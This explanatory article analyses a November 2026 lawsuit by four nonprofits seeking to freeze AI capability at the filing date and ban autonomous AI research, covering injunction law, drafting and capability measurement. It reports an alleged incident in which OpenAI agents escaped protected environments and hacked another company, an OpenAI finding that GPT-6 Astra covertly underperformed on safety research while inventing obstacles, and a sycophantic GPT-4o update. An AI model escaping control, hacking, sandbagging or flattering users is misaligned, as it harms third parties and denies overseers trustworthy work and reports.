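# The injunction sought in November 2026 to bar AI models beyond the current frontier

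## The lawsuit and the order it asks for

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofit organisations sued five AI developers in the San Francisco Superior Court, a California trial court. They want a judge to forbid the companies to develop or deploy AI systems more capable than the best ones the companies had on that day. They also want the judge to stop AI systems from independently doing the research that leads to more capable ones. The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts halt unlawful business practices. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as health or safety. No ruling was publicly known by early December 2026.

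The plaintiffs sued in state court when the federal government had put few binding limits on the industry. President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves and Congress had not regulated them, though the Democrats who had just won back Congress were calling for rules, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord calls for companies to commission outside safety checks, but it has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

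### Models, agents and the frontier

The plaintiffs want to restrain both the development and the deployment of AI models beyond the current frontier. An AI model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from training instead of hand-written rules. During training, an automatic procedure feeds the model huge quantities of text, images and other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. The developer then tests the model and may deploy it by selling access to it, building it into a product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or using it inside the company. Deployment can come months after development, and some models never reach the public.

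An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions like a chatbot. Someone gives the agent a goal, and its model chooses a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next one. This repeats until the agent finishes or a person stops it. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the document that opened the case, takes its definition from OpenAI's own guide to building agents, which describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Agents matter to the suit because the incidents the plaintiffs allege, including an attack on another company's platform in July 2026, involved agents working without a person directing each step.

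A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs use the term the same way, for systems "at the leading edge of AI capability", and add that today's frontier systems are the least capable they will ever be. Because the frontier moves, a court order against "frontier models" in general would cover a different set of systems each year. The plaintiffs avoid this problem by tying their main request to a date.

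### The parties and their lawyers

The Irreplaceable Education Fund is the first plaintiff named in the caption, so the case's short name is *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI, the trading name of Future Tech Insights Inc. None of them is a public authority or an organisation whose computers the agents allegedly entered. They instead claim that they were injured by having to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. That claim bears on their standing, the legal right to bring the case.

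The defendants are seven legal entities from five developer groups. Anthropic PBC, Google LLC and Meta Platforms, Inc. are each named once. (PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.) OpenAI is named twice, as OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and as the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. SpaceX's AI division, best known for the chatbot Grok, is also named twice, as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) calls this division SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, while Ngugi (2026), in *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*, calls it SpaceXAI. Listing each entity matters because an injunction binds the parties to a case and those who act together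 with them, so a plaintiff who leaves out the company that does the work may win an order against the wrong one.

Three lawyers head the complaint, each from a different organisation. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, runs Platkin LLP in Newark. As an out-of-state lawyer, he needs the San Francisco court's permission to appear, which the caption marks as still to come. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, his firm had already filed a suit in that court on 5 March, weeks after the firm's launch, for a Pennsylvania woman who blames long conversations with ChatGPT for severe psychiatric problems.

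The other two are Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow LLP in Los Angeles and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Harrow's firm and Whitmer's group had already worked together against one of the defendants, xAI, the developer of Grok. Both supplied counsel for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the group filed in July with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society organisations, none of them parties to the case. The brief supported California's attorney general in a federal appeal that xAI had brought.

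### The two requests

A complaint ends with a prayer for relief, which lists what the plaintiffs want the court to order. EconoTimes published the most specific press account of this prayer, but it paraphrases it, so the filed wording may differ in ways that would matter to a judge.

The plaintiffs first ask for a limit on capability. The order would bar the defendants from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than "their most capable systems" on the day of the complaint, 12 November 2026. The court would have to compare every later system with those the companies had on that date.

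They ask separately for an autonomous-research ban, which would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research and development aimed at more capable systems. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. EconoTimes describes the request both as a limit on what the companies may use AI systems for and as a limit on what the AI systems may do. A court could directly enforce only the first, because a judge can order and punish a company and its staff, but not software.

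Other reports describe a broader order. The Associated Press story on ABC News says the plaintiffs are asking a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying "new AI models", with no mention of capability. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, refers to an order against further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A ban on new models would forbid a model that cost a tenth as much to run as a company's best existing one and did no better at anything, whereas a capability limit would allow it. A ban on further development of ChatGPT might also cover changes unrelated to the model, such as a redesigned menu.

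The narrower reading is more likely. EconoTimes describes the comparison with the filing date in specific terms that a reporter is unlikely to have invented, and Ngugi independently describes a limit on how capable commercial systems may become. The wire services probably condensed the request. The plaintiffs' own publicity fits either reading. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announces a suit to stop "development of advanced AI systems".

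The two requests rest on five business practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists them as recursive self-improvement of AI systems, developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all intellectual tasks) or superintelligence (AI far beyond them), deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Although three of the five practices concern deployment, and the plaintiffs contend that existing systems already break the law and cause harm, neither request, as reported, would take an existing system out of use.

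### Kinds of injunction

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge can hold a party who disobeys one in contempt of court and impose fines or jail. The plaintiffs titled their filing a complaint "for injunctive relief", and press accounts mention no claim for money. The state seeks penalties as well as an order in its own suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which was brought in the same court and also under the UCL.

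Courts issue injunctions at three stages of a case, and "the plaintiffs want an injunction" can mean any of them.

A temporary restraining order is an emergency injunction that keeps things as they are until a proper hearing. A judge can grant one within about a day, on little evidence and, in extreme cases, before the other side has had a chance to answer. It therefore lasts only a short time. When a California judge issues one without notice to the defendant, state law requires a hearing within 15 days, or 22 if there is good cause.

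A judge can grant a preliminary injunction after that hearing, or without having issued a restraining order first. Both sides submit sworn evidence and written arguments, and the judge, without a jury, provisionally estimates who is likely to win and who would suffer more in the meantime. The order can last until the case ends, which may take years. When issuing it, the judge has not yet decided whether the defendant broke the law.

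A court issues a permanent injunction as part of its final judgment, so the plaintiffs must first prove their claim, at trial or by some shorter route. "Permanent" means the order has no set end date, though a court can change or lift it if circumstances change.

Courts rule separately on requests for a restraining order and a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes a case in which a federal court in Minnesota refused both. On 27 July 2026, xAI challenged a state law against "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate images that were not in the original picture, and two days later it asked for both orders. The judge refused the restraining order on 31 July because xAI had waited until three days before the law took effect. The court denied the preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had let three months pass before suing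 and had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot repair. Federal practice does not bind a California judge, but courts generally are wary of a plaintiff who claims an emergency but has delayed.

### The case in its first weeks

A complaint opens a case but does not by itself produce an order. Even if it explicitly asks for a preliminary injunction, a judge will not consider the request until the plaintiffs file a separate motion or application with evidence. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI in June 2026 but waited until September to ask the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, Claims Journal reported. That motion was still pending in mid-November.

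The San Francisco plaintiffs do not appear to have moved for a preliminary injunction or applied for a restraining order. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports neither, and it doesn't mention an assigned judge, a hearing date or a move to federal court. The plaintiffs' published copy of the complaint leaves the case number blank, which is normal because the court assigns the number on filing. The coverage could have missed a motion, since one can sit for weeks on the docket, the court's authoritative record of filings, before a reporter notices it.

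Meta declined to comment, according to Claims Journal, and the other defendants did not immediately reply to either wire service. No defendant had filed a response in court by 13 November, Bot Mutiny reported, but none was due yet. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after the plaintiffs formally deliver the papers, and federal law gives them the same period to move the case to federal court, so both deadlines would fall in mid-December at the earliest. A defendant who stays in state court usually responds first with a demurrer, an argument that the plaintiffs would have no valid claim even if every fact they allege were true.

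The absence of a motion matters more in this case than in most because the plaintiffs' main request uses a baseline set at the filing date. A civil case of this size commonly takes more than a year to reach trial, and the companies may keep building until a judge orders otherwise. If a court ruled for the plaintiffs in 2028, customers would already have systems well past that baseline. The court would have to order the companies to withdraw them or pick a later baseline and accept everything built in the meantime.

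## What the order would forbid, clause by clause

A company can obey an injunction only if it can tell what the injunction prohibits, and a judge deciding whether to punish the company has to compare its conduct with the order's wording. The nonprofits' requests use ordinary words such as "developing", "system" and "autonomously", each of which AI companies use in more than one sense.

### How clear an injunction must be

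The leading California decision, the state Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* of 1997, concerned a street gang. The city of San Jose had sued 38 alleged members for creating a public nuisance, a theory the nonprofits also use, and won a preliminary injunction covering a four-block neighbourhood. The order barred the defendants from appearing in public there with anyone known to belong to the gang, and from annoying or harassing people known to have complained about it. A lower appeal court struck out both provisions, partly for vagueness, but the Supreme Court restored them. It required only "reasonable certainty", and considered the circumstances of the case as well as the order's wording. The order didn't specify whether a defendant had to know that a companion was a gang member, so the court read that requirement into it.

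Parts of this reasoning would help the nonprofits. The California Supreme Court repeated an older principle that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. It also held that a person who complains of vagueness must show that the rule is unclear in their own case or in every case. A company whose new model beat its old one at nearly everything would therefore gain little by describing a hypothetical model that was better at chemistry and worse at French. But the justices upheld the ban on associating partly because it applied only in a small area, and the gang members were as free as anyone else outside it. The capability limit, by contrast, would restrict the central business of at least two of the defendants wherever they operated.

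The California Court of Appeal's *Gascon v. HomeAdvisor, Inc* (2020) is closer to the present case, because it began in the same San Francisco court under the same Unfair Competition Law. HomeAdvisor, which matches householders with tradespeople, advertised "background-checked" professionals but generally checked only the owner of each business. After five hearings on the wording, the trial judge issued a preliminary injunction that named 24 forbidden advertisements and 14 permitted ones. It let many of the forbidden ones keep running for some months with a disclaimer. HomeAdvisor still called the order vague. The appeal court disagreed, holding that an order must give the company a standard to follow and the court a standard for judging violations, but need not describe forbidden acts "with microscopic precision".

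In the same opinion, the judges relied on a 1977 decision about the words "first class". The order in that case barred a company from describing goods or services as first class unless they matched the highest quality available in the area, and it survived a vagueness challenge. Among these cases, its wording is the closest to "more capable than", since it also sets a limit by comparison rather than by number. But comparing two AI models is harder for a judge than comparing two hotel rooms, because it takes a battery of tests whose results may conflict.

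The nonprofits have asked for a limit tied to capability and a date, which at least avoids the vagueness that got an earlier California injunction reversed. In that case, San Diego's city attorney sued the grocery-delivery company Instacart for treating its shoppers as independent contractors. The trial judge disliked both of the city's draft orders and signed a much simpler one of his own, which forbade Instacart to fail "to comply with California employment law" in its treatment of those shoppers. In *The People of the State of California v. Maplebear, Inc* (2021), the California Court of Appeal reversed the order as "impermissibly vague", particularly because voters had changed the law in the meantime. (Maplebear is Instacart's corporate name.) The opinion is unpublished, so the AI companies could not cite it as precedent, but an order against "unsafe" or "unlawful" AI development would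 have the same fault. It would leave the companies to work out what those words cover, which is the question in dispute.

A judge may reject loose wording even if the defendants don't object. In *Order to Show Cause Re*, the Los Angeles judge Armen Tamzarian (2025) considered a claim against a cannabis company that had not defended itself. He found that the plaintiff had met every requirement for a default judgment, but still called the proposed injunction impermissibly vague.

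Breadth is a separate problem from vagueness. The best-known AI example is *Concord v. Anthropic*, a federal copyright case that music publishers brought over song lyrics in the training data for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The publishers sought a preliminary injunction against using their lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi Lee refused it in March 2025, finding that they had not shown irreparable harm. She also thought the request too broad because it covered the 500 or so songs listed in the complaint plus a far larger catalogue that kept changing, so Anthropic would have struggled to know which songs to leave out. The finding on harm was enough to defeat the motion, so the ruling is only modest evidence that breadth alone would defeat a request. According to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, plaintiffs may find it easier to win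 guardrails or narrow operational commitments than a broad "stop training" injunction, since courts may hesitate to regulate a new industry before hearing the full case.

The publishers' request covered a growing list of things, but each could be identified. The nonprofits' request has a fixed date, but the difficulty is that nobody can list in advance what falls within the category it covers.

### "Developing"

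Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining, often the most expensive, teaches it to predict text and other data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from this later training. If "developing" meant only pretraining, a company could take a model it had on 12 November 2026, train it for months on harder problems and end up well past the baseline. The word must therefore cover the later stages for the capability limit to work as the nonprofits intend.

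It is harder to say when a violation would occur. A model can do almost nothing when training begins, and it gains ability gradually until it reaches the baseline. If the order forbids only the result, a model that exceeds the baseline, a company could lawfully train up to that point but would need to test the model often enough to stop in time. If the order forbids the attempt, the violation begins on the first day of training, and the court has to decide what the company was trying to make. Companies leave evidence of this, because they forecast in writing how good a model will be before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. A judge could follow the gang case and read in a knowledge requirement, so that a company violates the order by training a model that it knows, or plainly ought to know, will exceed the baseline. If a model exceeded the baseline unexpectedly, the company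 would then have reason to stop training but would not be in contempt.

Small experiments are hard to classify under the order. Researchers routinely train models a thousandth the size of a flagship to compare training recipes for the next one. None of these small models is more capable than the baseline, so read literally, the order would not cover them. Yet the experiments are a large part of what people at these companies mean by developing a new model. A broad reading would also cover data collection and perhaps chip design, and would permit little, if anything, that an AI research department does. A narrow reading would let each company prepare everything for a bigger model and wait for the order to lapse. I would be surprised if a judge chose the broad reading without clear words requiring it, because it would stop so much ordinary and harmless research.

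### "Deploying" and "system"

AI companies use new models internally to write code and run tests before they sell them, sometimes for months. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint opens with an incident from this period, alleging that hundreds of agents escaped protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis of the 63-page complaint, adds that OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations at the time and has acknowledged the incident. If the order defined deployment only as release to customers, it would not cover the plaintiffs' first example of why they need an order.

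The ban on deployment would add to the ban on development because only the word "deploying" would cover models that the companies finish while the case is pending.

"System" could mean a trained model alone, or the model together with the software, tools and computing power around it. The same model can solve more problems if it has a web browser, a place to run code and an hour to work instead of a minute. Several hundred copies that share their findings can solve still more. If "system" means only the model, a company could improve everything around it without limit as long as it left the model unchanged. If the word covers the rest too, a programmer who connected last year's model to a better search tool might have built a forbidden system. A customer, who is not a party to the case, might do the same, and the court would have to decide whether the developer was responsible.

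The press accounts do not make clear which meaning the plaintiffs intend. EconoTimes uses "systems" throughout its description of the capability limit but switches between "systems" and "models" when it describes the autonomous-research ban. The plaintiffs' allegations support the wide meaning, because they are mostly about agents, and an agent is a model with tools. The wide meaning also makes the baseline harder to establish. A court would need to know which tools and how much computing power each company's best system had on 12 November. Otherwise, the companies could argue that any later improvement was already possible on that date.

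### Whose most capable systems?

The phrase "their most capable systems" could limit each defendant to the level of its own best system, or all five to the level of the best system any of them had. Hetzscholdt writes "most advanced" where EconoTimes has "most capable", but both use "their", which allows either reading. Neither account specifies whether unreleased systems count.

The four possible readings would treat SpaceX's Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 differently. On 10 November, two days before the suit, Elon Musk described the unreleased Grok 4.8 as "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that the next version, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), an International Business Times UK story.

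| Reading of "their most capable systems" | What SpaceX could do |
|---|---|
| A limit for each company, counting only released systems | Release nothing better than the best Grok available on 12 November, which could rule out Grok 4.8 |
| A limit for each company, counting unreleased systems | Release Grok 4.8, but not build a better Grok 5 |
| A shared limit, counting only released systems | Build Grok 5 up to the level of the best model that any of the five had released |
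| A shared limit, counting unreleased systems | Build Grok 5 up to the level of the best model that any of the five held, perhaps without knowing what that level was |

Separate limits would lock in the companies' November 2026 ranking. Anthropic could keep selling Opus 5.5 while a court forbade SpaceX to build an equally capable model. Meta, whose models trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would be in the same position as SpaceX. That is an odd request under the Unfair Competition Law, as the trailing companies would surely point out. The nonprofits could answer that a shared limit would let the slower companies keep building until they caught up, exposing the public to the most dangerous systems from five developers instead of two or three. Separate limits are stricter and probably better suited to plaintiffs who allege that all these companies are already breaking the law, though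 a shared limit is easier to defend as fair.

Whether unreleased systems count is a pressing question because so many models appeared around the filing date. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 date from the same month, and Google's Gemini 4 was in use by early December. If only released systems count, a model released on 11 November helps to set the limit, and an identical one released on 13 November may violate it. If finished but unreleased systems count too, the release date hardly matters, because developers normally test a model for weeks after training it. Any of these models released later in November had very likely finished its main training by the 12th.

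A company spokesperson told Reuters, as Bot Mutiny relays, that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after Florida's court filing and will not resume until it has additional safeguards. OpenAI may therefore have held a partly trained model on 12 November that was already better than anything it sold. Counting that model would raise OpenAI's limit, perhaps considerably, and so reward the company for work it had stopped on safety grounds. Leaving it out would force OpenAI to abandon the model, even if the safeguards proved excellent.

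Each rule also rewards the wrong conduct. A baseline of released systems penalises a company that held a model back for further testing and favours a rival that rushed to release its own. A baseline that includes everything a company had in private gives the highest limit to the company that had gone furthest in secret. Completed training is probably the least bad baseline, because companies keep dated records of when a training run ended and a judge could inspect them without making them public.

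### Where autonomous research begins

Models already write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so how much the ban on autonomous research would forbid depends almost entirely on what counts as "autonomously" conducting or directing research.

Nobody would call it autonomous research when a model suggests the next few lines of a program and a researcher accepts or rejects them. A researcher may instead describe an experiment and leave an agent to write the code, fix the errors and report the result. The agent works alone for an hour or a day, but a person chose the question and the method. A more autonomous agent runs an experiment, looks at the result and decides what to try next, perhaps through dozens of rounds overnight. In the most autonomous case, an AI system decides which lines of research to pursue, divides the computing power among them and assigns the work to other agents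 or to people.

"Direct" fits the last of these well, and it would apply even if human researchers carried out every experiment. "Conduct" most naturally begins where the agent chooses the next experiment. It arguably begins earlier, since a laboratory assistant who follows instructions also conducts research in an everyday sense. Simple automation also makes the wording hard to apply. Researchers have for years used simple search programs that try hundreds of training settings to find the best. Developers also use existing models to write practice problems for new ones and to grade the answers, thousands of times an hour, without a person checking each one. A ban that covered these methods would extend well beyond recursive self-improvement to the routine training of almost any modern model.

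An employee who approves two hundred proposed experiments in a morning has directed little of the research, so human approval, though an obvious dividing line, can be a weak one. It is more useful to know whether the employee understood the choice and how much computing power the agent could use before someone checked again.

The purpose of research can also be hard to establish. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, OpenAI used matched coding tasks, framed in one version as safety research and in the other as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the first version and about 16% in the second. If similar work can pass as either kind of research,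 a court would have difficulty telling which kind a project is. A company could describe a forbidden project as a permitted one, and an honest company might not be sure which it has. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

The reported request also leaves unclear what a model would have to be "more capable" than. If the
comparison is with the filing-date baseline, an agent could freely improve a small model that stayed below it. The comparison could instead be with the system being improved, which would rule out automated work on that small model as well. The first reading is more sensible, because a model far below the frontier adds little to the dangers the plaintiffs describe, but the order would have to state it.

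### Clearer wording

A judge is free to write an order that differs from the one the plaintiffs propose, and the HomeAdvisor injunction is a good model for how to do it: a general rule, followed by concrete examples on each side of the line. For the capability limit, the rule might read:

> No defendant may start or continue training a model that it expects, or should expect from its own forecasts, to exceed the Baseline. No defendant may let anyone, including its own staff, use such a model except to test whether it exceeds the Baseline. The Baseline is the best result that any model in Schedule A achieves on the tests in Schedule B, with the tools and computing power in Schedule C. Schedule A lists every model that any defendant had finished training by 12 November 2026.

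This version adopts a shared limit and counts unreleased models. The court could keep Schedule A confidential and give all five companies only the resulting scores, so that SpaceX would know its limit without learning about Anthropic's unreleased models. "Training" covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The examples could expressly permit security fixes, cheaper versions of existing models and experiments below a stated size, and forbid a company to resume a paused training run that its own forecasts put above the Baseline.

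The wording fixes the tools and computing power for the tests, so it leaves the companies free to build better software around an old model, or to run a thousand copies where they once ran ten. The nonprofits might find that hard to accept because their leading example involved hundreds of agents at once. They could ask for a separate limit on how many agents may work together without supervision, which would be easier to define than the capability of a "system". The choice of tests in Schedule B is a larger problem that careful drafting cannot solve.

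For the autonomous-research ban, the rule could turn on who makes the decision:

> In work intended to produce a model above the Baseline, no defendant may let an AI system choose the next experiment or training run, or assign research to people or other AI systems, unless a named employee has reviewed and approved that choice before the work begins.

Under this rule a model could complete code, and an agent could run an experiment that a researcher had specified, but it could not work through the night choosing its own. The court could exempt automatic searches within a range that a person had set beforehand. It could also cap the computing power that a single approval covers, which would make mass approval less useful. The word "intended" remains the weak point, for the reason OpenAI's matched tasks illustrate. One remedy is to drop the word and apply the rule to all research on training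 methods for large models, though this would slow some safety work.

The capability limit and the autonomous-research ban overlap. If a court forbade the companies to train anything above the Baseline, the research ban would mainly affect the work done before a training run. It would matter much more if the court refused the capability limit. In the HomeAdvisor opinion, the California Court of Appeal described an earlier case in which judges struck certain vague language from a preliminary injunction and otherwise rejected the vagueness challenge. A San Francisco judge who thought the capability limit too broad could likewise consider the research ban by itself. If the judge granted only that ban, the companies could keep building more capable models as long as people chose the experiments.

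## How a court could measure whether a model is more capable

A judge who based the capability limit on a list of tests would still have to choose the tests. Lawmakers, companies and researchers already sort AI models in several ways: by name, by the amount of computation used to build them, by average score across many tests, by the length of task they can finish, and by the particular dangers they pose. Nobody designed these measures to decide whether a company had disobeyed a court, and they can give conflicting results for the same model.

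### Why capability has no single order

Two AI models often can't be ranked by capability, because one may be better at some tasks and worse at others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering alone it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If Fable 5.1 had been the baseline, GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded the limit on the general score but not on the software engineering score.

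An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the weight each test gets. Model A is the best model a company had on 12 November 2026, and model B is its proposed successor. Each is scored out of 100 on tests of programming, mathematics and biology. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 4 points either way, roughly what a test of 550 independent questions would give. The margin on the difference between two scores is wider, about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²), because both scores may be off. Averaging the difference over three tests narrows the margin again.

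| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 70 | 79 | +9 ± 5.7 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 61 | +1 ± 5.7 |
| Biology | 62 | 55 | −7 ± 5.7 |
| Average, equal weights | 64 | 65 | +1 ± 3.3 |
| Average, programming counts double | 65.5 | 68.5 | +3 ± 3.5 |
| Average, biology counts double | 63.5 | 62.5 | −1 ± 3.5 |

Model B is clearly better at programming and clearly worse at biology. It comes out ahead on average if the tests count equally and behind if biology counts double, so the choice of weights determines which model scores higher. In all three averages, though, the margin of error is larger than the difference, so the comparison is undecided. Whichever side had the burden of proof would fail, whether the nonprofits had to prove that B was more capable or the company had to prove that it wasn't. Halving the margins would take four times as many questions, and the equally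 weighted result would still be undecided, at +1 ± 1.6.

The court could avoid weighting the tests by calling a model more capable only if it beat the baseline on every test. Model B would then be lawful, and so would a far stronger model whose developer had let its biology score fall below the baseline. The opposite rule, that a better result on any one test is enough, would forbid Model B along with some models that were no better than the baseline. Suppose the court used 41 independent tests and treated a lead as real when it exceeded the 95% margin. A new model exactly as good as the old one would have a 2.5% chance of such a lead on each test by luck, so a company that released it would have about a 65% chance of breaking the order.

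### A list of permitted models

The court could avoid measuring capability by attaching to its order a list of the models that existed on 12 November. A trained model is a file of numbers, so the list could identify each one by a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard program computes from the file. The code changes completely if any number in the file changes. Any two experts would get the same code from the same file, with no margin of error.

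But a list of permitted models would amount to the ban on new models that the wire services described. It would rule out even a cheaper model that was no more capable. It would also prevent a company from retraining a model to remove a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A list would have let OpenAI go back to the previous version but not train a better-behaved one.

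A list also would not stop a company from giving a listed model better tools or running more copies of it. The list would be more useful as a safe harbour, a set of models that the companies could keep selling without testing.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Two laws already rely on it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer may argue that its model lacks them.

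Engineers can calculate the number of operations used in training either from the model and its training data or from the hardware. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of the six compute the model's output, and four work out how to adjust the parameter. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, also performs about 10²⁶ operations.

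A company has the logs to do either calculation accurately, while outsiders may be wrong by a factor of two or more. A court would find it harder to decide what to include. A developer may use an older model to write practice problems for the new one, or train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The court would have to decide whether the older or larger model's computation counts, and whether abandoned training runs do.

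Neither statutory threshold would work as the injunction's limit. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at several times 10²⁶ FLOP, so the frontier had passed both thresholds more than a year before the suit. The court would need a new threshold, presumably the most compute used to train any model as of the filing date.

Even an accurate figure for training compute is a poor proxy for capability, because algorithms improve. Studies of language models up to 2023 suggest that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a company that stayed at its 2026 level of compute could by late 2028 train a model as good as one that would have needed eight times as much with 2026 methods. By outside estimates, OpenAI also used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, which came out about five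 months earlier and did worse on most tests.

Training compute also leaves out what happens when someone uses the model. Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and they solve harder problems when allowed to write more. A developer can also have a model attempt a problem fifty times and keep the best attempt, or let an agent work overnight. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that without written reasoning, the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. With reasoning and tools, it could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Taking a week as 40 hours, that is 60 to 160 times as long, though the two figures come from different sets of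 tasks and the true ratio could be quite different. Training compute would be the same in both cases.

One large advantage of measuring compute is that a company knows the total before training starts. A court could therefore use compute to decide which training runs to monitor, and judge the finished model some other way.

### Capability indices

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests, or benchmarks, into one number, most simply by averaging them. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that compares commercial models, is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the company chooses the weights and changes the benchmarks as they become too easy for models. When it moved to a new version in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, although the models were the same.

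The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with a different problem, which is that developers and testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. A model that has taken only hard tests would look worse in a plain average than one that has taken only easy ones. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index combines 41 benchmarks by working out their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

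> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To move from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

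A Bayesian method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, giving a range of plausible values for each instead of a single best fit. A model's published score is the average of its range. It comes with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions are right. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values fix the scale for all the other scores.

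GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 makes little difference on any one test. With capabilities of 166 and 164, the formula gives expected scores of 98.7% and 98.0% on ARC-AGI, and 84% and 82% on WeirdML. A benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and an ideal difficulty of 165 would separate them better, at about 55% to 45%. But Epoch assumes, before looking at the data, that actual scores near the middle of a benchmark typically differ from the expected value by about ten points, so no single test could reliably tell these two models apart. The index could do so only by pooling dozens of results, and a model in its first week may have few. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

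An injunction would also need a stable index. Epoch refits its index as new results arrive, so the baseline model's score could change after the judge had signed the order. Freezing the set of benchmarks and testing old and new models side by side would solve this. It would also help that Epoch fixes the scale using two reference models, which have no uncertainty of their own, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If the best model of 12 November were one of the two, a later model's interval would describe its distance from the baseline, which is what the court needs to know.

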